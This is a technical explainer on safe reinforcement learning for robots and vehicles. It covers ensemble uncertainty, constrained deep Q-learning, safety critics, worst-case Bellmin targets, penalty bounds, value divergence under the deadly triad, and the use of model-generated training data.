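An ensemble can give some warning that its predictions are unreliable. Liu and colleagues use the variance of the networks' predictions to measure what the model hasn't learned. Suppose five networks predict how far a robot will be from a danger zone. In a familiar place they predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.014. In an unfamiliar place they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The average is 0.5 metres both times, but the agent has good reason to be more cautious in the second case.

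Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. If f₁, …, f_B are the predictions of B networks, f̄ is their average and y is the true value, then:

average of (f_b − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_b − f̄)²

The left side is the networks' average squared error, and the last term is their disagreement. If the networks all predict about 0.5 metres for the familiar place, but ice carries the robot to 0.1 metres from the zone, the average squared error is about 0.16, while the disagreement is still 0.0002.

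In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) observed this kind of failure in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Each of the three networks in their ensemble predicted the output of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.79-fold, but the networks' disagreement fell to 0.77 of its normal level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

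Their explanation is that the networks received the pusher's velocity directly and did not use the block's response to earlier pushes, which would reveal a slippery floor. Adding more varied networks of the same kind would therefore not help. The gap between the predicted and observed next frame did rise, by a factor of 2.08, but the agent can measure it only after acting.

Dreamer-type models are large, so designers often train a small separate ensemble to predict the next latent state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does this, partly because the main model's own predicted variance was unreliable. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested such an ensemble on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement among its members reflected the error of a single step, but did not reliably reflect the error that built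 up over a 50-step rollout.

The imagined rollouts tended to drift back towards situations that were common in the training data, where the networks agreed with each other even though the real system had gone somewhere else. Such a model could predict, with little disagreement, that a skid ends in normal driving. In the comparison, the predictions of an ensemble over measured state variables became erratic instead and its disagreement rose, which at least gives a warning.

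Distance from the training data also affects how well disagreement tracks the error of single predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured a rank correlation between the two of 0.678 on data from a policy trained on the task, but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour, where the agent would most need a warning.

### Checks before trusting the model

A model can have any of these faults and still have a low average prediction error, so the tests have to measure how well it predicts danger specifically. They should use whole episodes held out from training, as *SafeDojo* does for its obstacle-contact predictor, because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical.

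**Recall on hazardous steps** is the share of unsafe steps that the cost predictor flags. If the predictor misses one kind of danger entirely, giving cost more weight will not help. Shmueli and Shperberg show that the policy then has no direction in which to reduce that cost. Evaluations should therefore report recall separately for each kind of hazard, along with the false alarm rate, since a predictor that flags every step has perfect recall.

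A predictor that catches all of 30 independent incidents could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 incidents without a miss. Recall is also worth measuring on states that the model predicted several steps earlier, because recognising a collision at the moment of contact is too late to prevent it.

**Calibration** means that predicted probabilities match real frequencies. About 10 per cent of the steps with a predicted risk of 10 per cent should be unsafe. Predicted total cost should also match real total cost. If a model underestimates real cost by a third, a policy with an imagined cost of 25 has a real cost of about 37.

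Error bars can be badly calibrated too. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an ensemble's error bars at 100 steps contained the true outcome 15 per cent of the time instead of the intended 68 per cent. They were about five times too narrow, even though the networks had trained independently. An ensemble whose networks shared some of their layers did about twice as badly. Widening the error bars by a different factor for each rollout length worked on the original model, but succeeded in only 17 of 36 cases on a model that had never seen the test episodes.

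**Error by rollout length** shows how many steps ahead the model's predictions are usable. The designer gives the model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, then compares its predictions with what happened after, say, 1, 5, 15 and 50 steps. For a latent model, the comparison should be in physical units. Khan and Šiljak trained a small network to read the block's position from the latent state so they could express the error as a distance.

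*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that errors need to stay bounded and calibrated over the horizon planning requires. In the braking example, that horizon is three steps. If the car learns to drive faster, the horizon grows, and the designer needs to repeat all three checks with data from the new policy.

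## Deep Q-learning with a safety constraint

A model that predicts danger has to be combined with a method for choosing safe actions. Deep Q-learning suits an agent with only a few actions to compare, such as a car that can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. A designer can make it safer by lowering the reward for dangerous steps, removing dangerous actions from the agent's options, or subtracting a penalty for predicted danger from the values that the agent compares.

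### The update and a penalty in the reward

*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard update. The learner draws a past step from the replay buffer, in which action a in state s led to reward r and next state s′. It then computes a target:

y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce (y − Q(s, a))². Q̂ is the target network, an older copy of Q that holds the targets steady between updates.

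This formula does not include cost. The simplest fix is to replace r with r − λc, where λ is a fixed penalty, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that in a deterministic system, with any penalty above some finite threshold, the optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable and is also the best of the safe policies. In practice, a very large penalty can still lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

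The penalty needed for entering an unsafe state depends on the task. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches either a distant goal or a nearby unsafe state, both of which end the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than the loss for an ordinary step, the best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state, because that stops the losses sooner.

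For undiscounted tasks like this one, they prove that the reward for ending in an unsafe state must lie below both (R_min − R_max) · D/κ and R_min. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest expected time to finish. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of finishing safely. With rewards between −1 and 0 and D = 10, the threshold is −10 if κ = 1 and −100 if κ = 0.1. An agent whose actions have unreliable effects therefore needs a much larger penalty.

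When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested Q-learning on a small grid with lava, choosing the size of the penalty again involved a trade-off between safety and learning speed. Their own method estimates the penalty from the agent's learned values. This avoids hand-tuning, but an error in those values also changes the penalty.

### Ruling out actions

A designer can instead forbid dangerous actions outright. But if the designer trains an ordinary Q-network and filters out those actions only when the agent acts, the agent can earn less than the best safe route offers. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. An agent reaches a junction where the lower road leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper road leads to a second junction, where one path goes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1. Ordinary Q-learning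 values the upper road at 3, so the agent takes it. At the second junction the filter blocks the unsafe path, and the agent ends up with 1.

Their solution is to apply the filter inside the target as well:

y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′), with the maximum taken only over the safe actions in s′

The upper road is now worth 1, and the agent takes the lower road for a reward of 2.

Kalweit and colleagues tested this on lane changes in a traffic simulator. Every method learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps and had three actions: stay in lane, move left or move right. The constrained agent was the only one to satisfy all the constraints at every step, and it also drove fast. An agent that applied the filter only when acting never changed lanes in any training run. Agents trained with penalties either drove fast and broke many rules or drove slowly and broke few, even after a search over 50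 settings for each type of penalty. However, the collision check was active for the penalised agents too, so their violations were of the rules on keeping right and limiting lane changes.

The collision check used a hand-written prediction that assumed constant speeds. A learned world model could replace it, but with either one, the filter permits a dangerous action whenever the prediction fails to include the danger. To limit lane changes, a critic predicted, without discounting, how many the agent would make in the next 10 seconds, and the filter removed actions that would take the total above two.

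A critic can also learn which actions risk a violation. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one by bootstrapping, with the target

1 if s is a violation, and otherwise γ_safe · Q_safe(s′, a′)

The safety critic estimates the probability of a future violation, discounted by how far away it is. The agent may take only actions for which this estimate is at or below a threshold ε. The critic learns in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, before the agent starts the real task. It also has to learn from cautious behaviour. In a driving task, for example, if the data include early, reckless driving, a sensible action can look dangerous because of what the car did next. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which the threshold was already enforced.

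Discounting can lead the filter to allow an action that makes a crash unavoidable. When Thomas and colleagues tuned methods of this kind for a one-legged hopping robot, they settled on γ_safe = 0.6 and ε = 0.3. Take the earlier car at a distance of 6 and a speed of 3. If it keeps its speed for one step, it will crash two steps later even if it brakes. With those settings, a perfect critic scores keeping speed at 0.6³ = 0.216, which is below ε, so the filter allows it. One step later, braking scores 0.36 and keeping speed scores 0.6, so the filter blocks every action, but the crash is already unavoidable. With a discount of 0.7, the first score would have been 0.343, and the filter would have blocked the action in time. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports similar sensitivity in a point mass controlled by its acceleration, which moves much like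 this car. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

An agent also needs a fallback action when the filter rejects its choice. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a second policy takes over and tries to reduce the predicted risk. The task learner then stores the outcome under the action it proposed, not the one the robot carried out, so it learns what happens when it proposes something risky. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

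Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the risk critic beforehand on recorded violations, which they produced by methods such as steering the agent towards obstacles. In a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. The recovery policy could be a neural network or a planner that used a learned model to minimise the critic's score. The planner did much better on the block tasks, possibly because it made up for errors in the critic. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, which suggests that the critic had often detected the danger but the policy could not avert it.

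### A multiplier and the limits of greedy choice

Filters suit hard limits, but to keep average cost within a budget, methods usually use a multiplier λ, which rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, built a simple version called SafeDQN, which trains one Q-network on the reward minus the weighted cost, r − λc. Each large change in λ changes the rewards used to learn every Q-value, so the agent has to relearn those values, which is slow.

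An agent can instead learn reward values Q and cost values K separately and take the action with the highest Q − λK. A change in λ then affects its choices immediately, but Q and K still have to adjust to the new behaviour because both predict outcomes under the agent's current policy. The designer should also prevent K from falling below zero. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a soft actor-critic agent whose cost critic's estimates reached about −800, although true values could only lie between 0 and 100.

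Girstl and colleagues train one network to predict features of the states the agent will visit, and two small sets of weights convert these into reward and cost, so the agent doesn't have to learn the environment's dynamics twice. In a grid with two rooms and a cost budget of 5, this agent reached the goal within budget in over 60 per cent of episodes by the end of training, and in over 30 per cent with three rooms. SafeDQN did much worse in both grids, though it improved considerably in the two-room grid with longer training. With a single room, both agents succeeded in about 70 per cent of episodes.

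No choice of λ makes a greedy agent mix its actions, as the robot with two routes had to do for the best return. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action B, which has neither. Its budget is an average cost of 0.5. After the multiplier, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0, so a greedy agent can behave in only two ways unless the values tie:

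| Behaviour | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, when λ < 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B, when λ > 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally often (the optimum) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At λ = 1 the two actions have equal values, so the values don't determine how often to take each. If λ keeps adjusting, it fluctuates around 1 and the agent switches between the actions. Its average cost over training may be exactly 0.5, but the final saved network will either always choose A, which incurs twice the permitted cost, or always choose B, which gets no reward.

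Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues found the same problem in a patrol task (*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of these aims singles out the right policy. When they trained a policy by gradient steps while λ changed, λ crossed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only at about 390,000. The agent broke the constraint throughout that delay.

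They describe two remedies. A designer can average the action probabilities of all the policies from training, but this is impractical if each policy is a large network. Or the agent can receive λ as an input and keep updating λ after deployment, so that it alternates between A and B in the right proportion. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) similarly adds the accumulated excess cost to the state. A greedy agent can then choose A when its accumulated cost is below the allowed total and B when it is above. The paper's proof covers finite tables of states rather than neural networks, and it limits total violation over a long run, so the agent can still exceed the limit for a while.

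Choosing actions less greedily also helps. If the agent samples actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their values, it takes A and B equally often at λ = 1, and a small error in λ changes the proportions only slightly.

### Imagined transitions and the worst case

A deep Q-learning agent can add simulated steps to its replay buffer, as in Dyna, and so learn from simulated crashes. But errors in the model then directly affect the learned Q-values. If the model wrongly predicts that a car will pass through an obstacle, the target includes the highest Q-value available on the far side, and the agent learns to overvalue an action that would cause a crash.

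Thomas and colleagues propose a more cautious target for a model that predicts a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), instead of a single one. The set could hold one prediction from each network in an ensemble. Their *Bellmin* operator takes the worst state in the set and then the best action from there:

(BQ)(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The reward r̃ equals the normal reward except in unsafe states, where it is a penalty. Suppose keeping speed earns 3, and three networks predict next states with best values of 20, 18 and −9, where the third network predicts a crash. With γ = 0.99, the target is 12.6 using the average of these values and −5.9 using the worst. If braking is worth 10, the agent brakes only if it uses the worst case.

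If the set always contains the true next state, the resulting values never exceed the true optimal ones. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose one table of values is nowhere higher than another. Apply the Bellmin update to the lower table and the ordinary update, with the true next state, to the higher one. The minimum covers a set that includes the true next state, so the first result is still nowhere higher than the second.
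2. Start both updates from the same table and repeat them. By step 1, the Bellmin values stay at or below the ordinary ones after every round.
3. Each update shrinks the largest gap between any two tables by at least a factor of γ. Both sequences therefore settle on unique final values, and the inequality still holds between them.

The ordinary sequence settles on the true optimal values of the problem with the penalty, so the Bellmin values bound these from below.

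The argument assumes that the real environment is deterministic, that the agent computes the values exactly, and that the set contains the true next state for every state and action. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If all the networks share an error, the true next state is missing from the set, and even the worst prediction can be far too optimistic.

### How large the penalty must be

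A lower bound on value is useful for safety only if a violation has a low enough value. Thomas and colleagues treat a violation as a state that the agent never leaves, where it receives a reward of −C at every step. They work out how large C has to be to make the value of that state low enough.

Suppose an unsafe action leads to a violation at most H steps later. At best, the agent earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C from then on, for a return of

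[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least the minimum reward r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to have the higher value if the first expression is smaller than the second, which gives:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

In the car example, let the reward be the speed, so r_max is 3 and r_min is 0. The fatal action leads to a crash at the third step, so H = 3. The lemma of Thomas and colleagues uses H*, which is 2 here because it doesn't count the step taken by the unsafe action itself.

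| Steps used in the formula | C must exceed, at γ = 0.99 | C must exceed, at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| H = 3, from the unsafe action | 0.09 | 1.12 |
| H* = 2, from the irrecoverable state | 0.06 | 0.70 |

The difference can change the agent's choice. For example, a vehicle might choose between staying parked for no reward and earning 3 at each of three steps before crashing. With γ = 0.9 and C = 0.71, the crash route is worth 8.13 − 5.18 = 2.95, so the vehicle takes it. Raising C to 1.12 makes the route worth slightly less than 0, so the vehicle stays parked. A designer can avoid the problem by using a horizon longer than H*.

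These penalties look small because the agent receives them at every step after the crash. Their discounted totals at the crash are about 9.2 for γ = 0.99 and 11.2 for γ = 0.9. A designer who applies the penalty only once, as Massiani and colleagues do, would need a penalty of about that size. A single penalty of 0.09 would hardly deter a car that receives a reward of 3 per step. The required penalty also grows quickly when danger takes longer to appear. With H = 50, C must exceed 2.0 at γ = 0.99 and 579 at γ = 0.9.

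The penalty and the Bellmin values together give a test for safety. With C above the bound, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), and its Bellmin value is no higher than its true value. If at least one action has a Bellmin value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the greedy action is therefore safe. In unfamiliar states, the set of possible next states may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

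Thomas and colleagues also outline a version for random environments but did not test it. This version allows each action a small risk p, and its formula requires any action over this limit to lead to a violation within H steps with probability greater than p/γᴴ. A fixed penalty therefore may not separate an action with a risk just above p from one with a risk just below it.

### SMBPO in practice

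Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built from this theory, builds on soft actor-critic rather than deep Q-learning because it controls simulated robots with continuous joint torques. It still uses the Q-learning argument to set its penalty, based on the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. Its imagined rollouts start from real states and last 10 steps, and each training batch is 10 per cent real data and 90 per cent imagined.

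SMBPO was tested on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five random seeds each. The Hopper, Ant and Humanoid robots had to move forward without falling over, and the Cheetah robot had to run without its head touching the ground. A violation ended the episode. The model-free baselines were Recovery RL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, and two methods that put a multiplier on predicted risk. The other baselines were two versions of MBPO, the model-based algorithm that SMBPO extends. One had no penalty, and the other received a bonus for every step the robot stayed upright.

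SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of the model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations during training. This comparison alone does not show that the penalty was responsible, because a learned model also reduces the real experience an agent needs. Plain MBPO is a more informative comparison. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations, and raising C by hand reduced violations further but slowed the growth in reward. The test of Recovery RL was less complete because it included only the model-free version, which had been the weaker one on the block tasks.

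SMBPO also departs from the theory by training its critic towards the average target across the ensemble's networks instead of the worst case. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the worst case was too cautious and discouraged exploration. The lower bound therefore does not apply to the agent they tested, and the agent's low number of violations is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

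With three actions and five networks, a deep Q-learning agent could compute the worst case from only 15 value estimates per target. But it would probably have the same difficulty with exploration, because the networks' estimates tend to differ most where there is little data, and using the worst case would steer the agent away from the places where new data would improve the model.

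## Keeping value learning from diverging

The proof for Bellmin values assumes that the agent computes them exactly. A neural network only approximates values, and training it by bootstrapping can make its errors grow until an estimate is thousands of times larger than any return the agent could earn. This can happen to both reward and cost critics. A learned world model can stop this error growth or cause it, depending largely on where its rollouts end.

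### A two-state example

Values can grow without limit when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination known as the *deadly triad*. With function approximation, states share weights, so changing one state's value also changes the values of others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the triad with a two-state example from the 1990s.

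In a simpler version, the first state always leads to the second, and the second ends the episode. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The critic has a single weight w and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The discount factor is 0.99 and the step size is 0.1.

Suppose the agent updates only the first state. The target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is 0.98w above the current estimate. The update adds 0.1 × 0.98w to w, which multiplies it by 1.098. This moves the first state's value towards its target but raises the target by almost twice as much. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its original size. If w starts below zero, it becomes a large negative number.

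Updating the second state corrects this. Its target is 0 and its estimate is 2w, so the error is −2w. Changing w changes this estimate by twice as much, which doubles the step, so the update adds 0.1 × 2 × (−2w) = −0.4w. If the agent calculates both updates from the same w, each sweep over the two states multiplies w by 1 + 0.098 − 0.4 = 0.698, and w soon approaches zero.

Taking away any one ingredient also stops the growth:

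- With a separate table entry for each state, the first value would settle at 0.99 times the second and stay there.
- Without bootstrapping, the first state's target would be the actual return of 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the agent would update the second state as often as the first, because it visits both in every episode.

In the original version, the second state leads back to itself instead of ending the episode. That state's target is then 1.98w, slightly below its estimate of 2w, so updating it lowers w by only 0.4 per cent. Updating both states equally often still multiplies w by 1.094 per sweep, and it takes about 25 updates of the second state to offset one of the first. On-policy data provides these updates because an agent that reaches the second state stays there.

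### Where the rollouts stop

Suppose that the agent's replay buffer contains only steps from the first state. A world model can supply the missing step from the second. If imagined rollouts start in the first state and continue through the second to the end of the episode, the agent trains the values of both states and w shrinks. Some rollouts can stop at the second state. One update of the second state after every five of the first reduces w by about 4 per cent per round, but one after every six lets w grow by 5 per cent.

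The model doesn't have to be perfect either. If it wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for leaving the second state, w settles at about 0.66. The estimates are then 0.66 and 1.32 when they should both be 0, but they stay bounded.

If the rollouts always stop on arrival at the second state, training updates only the first state, so w grows by 9.8 per cent per update even if every prediction is correct. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *edge-of-reach* if a rollout can reach it only on its last step, whatever the policy. Training targets use the value of such a state, but no update corrects that value. Designers keep rollouts short to limit compounding model error, but shorter rollouts make these states more common.

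Sims and colleagues studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings and a model. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept everything else the same, expecting better predictions to help. On one set of recordings of a two-legged walking robot, the normalised score of a leading method fell from 87.7 to 7.2. The score fell from 106.6 to 17.2 for a hopping robot and hardly changed for the running HalfCheetah.

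The method relied on a penalty for model uncertainty, which tends to be high far from the recorded data. Edge-of-reach states also tend to lie there, so the penalty had been holding down their values by accident. With a perfect model, the penalty was zero and the values exploded. Overestimated rewards could not explain this, because they would have had to be around 100 million, and the rewards the agent sampled stayed below 10.

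A simpler test on a two-dimensional plane supports this explanation. Episodes lasted 30 steps, but rollouts only 10. Although the model was exact, the trained policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

In practice, nobody has those correct values. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, which trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate in each target. The critics' estimates differ most for states none of them has trained on, so the lowest estimate there is usually well below the average. With the true simulator, RAVL scored 101.2 on the walking task.

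An agent that keeps collecting real data may also correct the values at the edge by eventually visiting it and starting new rollouts from there. A safe agent may never do so if the edge lies close to a hazard. The values could then remain uncorrected in the states where the agent most needs an accurate estimate of cost.

### When deep Q-networks diverge

The two-state example has one weight, while a deep Q-network has many and can represent the values of different states more independently. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that adding even one learnable parameter to their example changed the outcome. The values first rose sharply, then recovered and converged to 0.

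"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" reports training deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. Rewards were limited to between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. The paper counts any run with an estimate beyond that bound as *soft divergence*.

The value estimates never grew without limit, but many passed a million before typically falling back below 100. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 61 per cent of runs, and agents tended to play worse in those runs. Two changes to the target made a large difference.

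The target network, an older copy of the critic, prevents an update from immediately raising its own target. In the two-state example, this slows the growth of w but does not stop it. If the agent copies the weights every 100 updates, w approaches 1.98 times its old value between copies, so it takes almost 1,400 updates to grow as much as it would in 100 without the target network.

*Double Q-learning* addresses a different problem, which is that the maximum over noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Double Q-learning picks the action with one network and takes its value from another, so if one network overestimates an action, the inflated value is less likely to be used. In the Atari experiments, this separation alone reduced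 soft divergence to 33 per cent. The usual form, which also takes the value from the target network, reduced it to about 10 per cent.

Bootstrapping later also reduced soft divergence, from 94 per cent of runs when plain Q-learning bootstrapped after one step to 21 per cent when it first added up ten steps of real rewards. Replaying surprising transitions more often raised the rate for double Q-learning from 2 to 23 per cent at the strongest setting. In safe agents, replaying rare unsafe steps more often helps a cost predictor detect unsafe steps, but it also shifts the critics' data away from what the current policy would produce. A designer can oversample unsafe steps for the predictor and sample more evenly for the critics.

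### A test for stability

The Bellmin values settle on a single answer because their update is a *contraction*, meaning that it always shrinks the largest gap between two sets of values by at least a fixed factor. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out when a deep Q-learning update has this property. For small steps, the values after an update are approximately:

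new Q = Q + α · K · D · (target − Q)

Here α is the step size and D contains the share ρ of each state-action pair in the replay buffer. Each entry K_ij measures how strongly an update at pair j changes the value of pair i. The three ingredients of the triad therefore appear separately, as K for function approximation, D for the data and the target for bootstrapping. If K stays constant, the update is a contraction when every pair i meets two conditions:

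- α · K_ii · ρ_i < 1
- (1 + γ) · Σ |K_ij| · ρ_j ≤ (1 − γ) · K_ii · ρ_i, with the sum over all other pairs j

The first condition prevents overshooting. In the two-state example with a step size of 0.6, each update of the second state would multiply w by −1.4, so w would change sign and grow in magnitude every time. The second condition limits how much updates to other state-action pairs can disturb a pair's value. At γ = 0.99, their combined influence must be at most 1/199 of the influence of the pair's own update. A pair missing from the buffer violates this condition as soon as any other update affects its value.

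Achiam and colleagues call the second condition extremely restrictive. The two-state example misses it by a factor of about 400 even with equal updates of both states, yet w converges, so failing the condition is weak evidence of divergence. The analysis is more useful for diagnosis, because it distinguishes problems with different remedies: too large a step, too little data, or a network that generalises too strongly between states. These problems can reinforce each other. If generalisation raises the value of a state-action pair missing from the data, bootstrapping passes the increase to earlier states, and generalisation from those states raises the missing pair's value again.

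In 2019, most remedies for divergence changed the data or the targets, and few addressed how an update on one example changes the value estimates for others. Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that cancels this unwanted influence between the examples in each training batch. It was stable on standard simulated robots without target networks, but it required a lot of computation.

### Normalisation in place of a target network

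*Layer normalisation* is a remedy that takes less computation. It rescales a network layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread for each input. In the two-state example, the estimates diverge because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's. If both features had size 1, both estimates would be w, and updating only the first state would multiply w by 0.999. Making the features equal in this way would also make the two states indistinguishable, but a wide layer can produce outputs of a standard size that still differ between states.

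*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. With a sufficiently wide normalised layer and a small penalty on the weights, bootstrapped updates converge even on off-policy data and without a target network. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also guarantees only that the average update falls to zero, which can happen at wrong values, so a cost critic can converge and still underestimate danger.

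The PQN algorithm is Q-learning with normalisation, many parallel copies of the environment and no large replay buffer. Its targets combine real rewards over several steps with bootstrapped estimates. In a problem designed to make bootstrapping diverge, most of the improvement in stability came from normalisation and little from the weight penalty. On a representative set of ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) has since built on PQN with a different network for processing the game images.

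PQN starts with entirely random actions, and a real robot should not explore like that near people. The parallel copies could run inside a learned world model, but any danger missing from the model would be missing from every copy.

The same proof shows why on-policy training can also break down. Gallici and colleagues split the possible instability into two parts. One comes from the mismatch between the data and the policy, and disappears when the data are on-policy. The other comes from the curvature of a nonlinear network, and remains even with on-policy data. PPO's critics usually bootstrap through such a network, so PPO is not guaranteed to converge in general, and neither is a cost critic trained alongside it. The proof shows only that this instability is possible in theory, not how often it happens in practice.

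### A small amount of imagined data

An off-policy critic may have to rely on value estimates for actions that are missing from its data. Suppose an old policy drove the robot to a doorway and turned left, but the current policy would turn right. To update the step before the doorway, the critic uses its estimate for turning right, even though the buffer may contain no example of that turn.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a simulated dog learning to walk. They set aside 5 per cent of the agent's transitions, then reset the simulator to those states and tried the current policy's actions. The critic's error was larger for these actions than for the recorded ones. Its overestimation also grew with more updates per real step, a common way to get more from limited data.

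MAD-TD replaces 5 per cent of each training batch with imagined one-step transitions, which start from a recorded state and take the action that the current policy would choose. With these transitions, both the extra error on the current policy's actions and the early overestimation disappeared. In the two-state example, correcting the second state in one update out of 20 would not stop the growth, so deep networks evidently need less correction than a critic with one weight.

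When the imagined transitions used random actions, performance fell to about the level of an agent without model data. Smaller models helped less, although one with 64 hidden units still helped somewhat. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that a model can be more reliable here than the critic because training the policy in effect searches for actions that the critic overrates, whereas the model's errors don't depend on that search. This explanation is more convincing when the model generates single steps and a small share of the data than when it generates long rollouts, where a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors.

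MAD-TD also has a safety advantage over the common practice of periodically resetting the networks. A reset can restore stable learning, but it returns the robot to near-random behaviour. Resets brought little further benefit when MAD-TD trained on imagined data.

### When most of the data is imagined

MBPO, which SMBPO extends, relies much more heavily on its model, which generates 95 per cent of each batch in a standard setup. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with soft actor-critic, the same learner without the model. MBPO learned faster on six robot tasks from OpenAI's Gym. But on six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, it never did better than a random policy. The follow-up paper reports seven such tasks. Rollouts lasted only one step, so compounding error was not the cause.

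That follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traced the failures to two details of the model. The model predicted the reward and the next state together without bringing them to a common scale. An output that varies by about 10 can contribute 10,000 times as much squared error as one that varies by about 0.1, so training may do little to fit the smaller one. On a task where a humanoid has to stand, the predicted rewards clustered near zero although the real ones were well above it. Almost all the critic's data had these low rewards, so its estimates collapsed too.

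The model also predicted the change in state instead of the next state. This usually makes learning easier, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain. Rescaling the outputs and predicting the next state directly let MBPO outperform soft actor-critic on five of the seven tasks, but neither change was enough alone. Two MBPO variants that filter or penalise uncertain predictions still failed on the humanoid task until they received the same two changes.

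The two remaining failures were on hopping tasks. Removing a contact sensor, whose signal jumps abruptly, let the repaired agent match soft actor-critic on one of them. Many cost signals also record contact, so such abrupt signals deserve attention in a safe agent's model.

These experiments did not include a cost, but a cost output could fail in the same way. If a model predicts a cost that is usually 0 alongside large changes in position and speed, training may push the predicted cost towards zero. The cost critic, which is trained mostly on imagined data, would then learn that almost nothing is dangerous. SMBPO is less vulnerable to this problem because an engineer specifies which states are violations.

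### Why the direction of the error matters for safety

In the two-state example, the sign of the initial error determines whether the estimate rises or falls. Suppose the critic estimates cost, the true cost is 0, and w starts at 0.01. After 100 updates of the first state alone, w is about 115, which is more than the discounted cost could ever be if each step costs at most 1. If w starts at −0.01, it ends at about −115.

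A cost critic that overestimates costs can make the agent freeze, because every route appears to exceed the budget. The agent then collects no data that could show the routes to be safe, so the error can persist indefinitely. A critic that underestimates costs lets the agent exceed the budget, and real experience can correct it only after the agent has caused the harm the critic should have predicted. An agent that trains entirely inside its world model doesn't get even this correction before deployment.

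Van Hasselt and colleagues saw some Q-learning agents play reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, apparently because the best actions still had the highest estimates. A correct ranking is not enough for a cost critic or for a cost learned from preferences.

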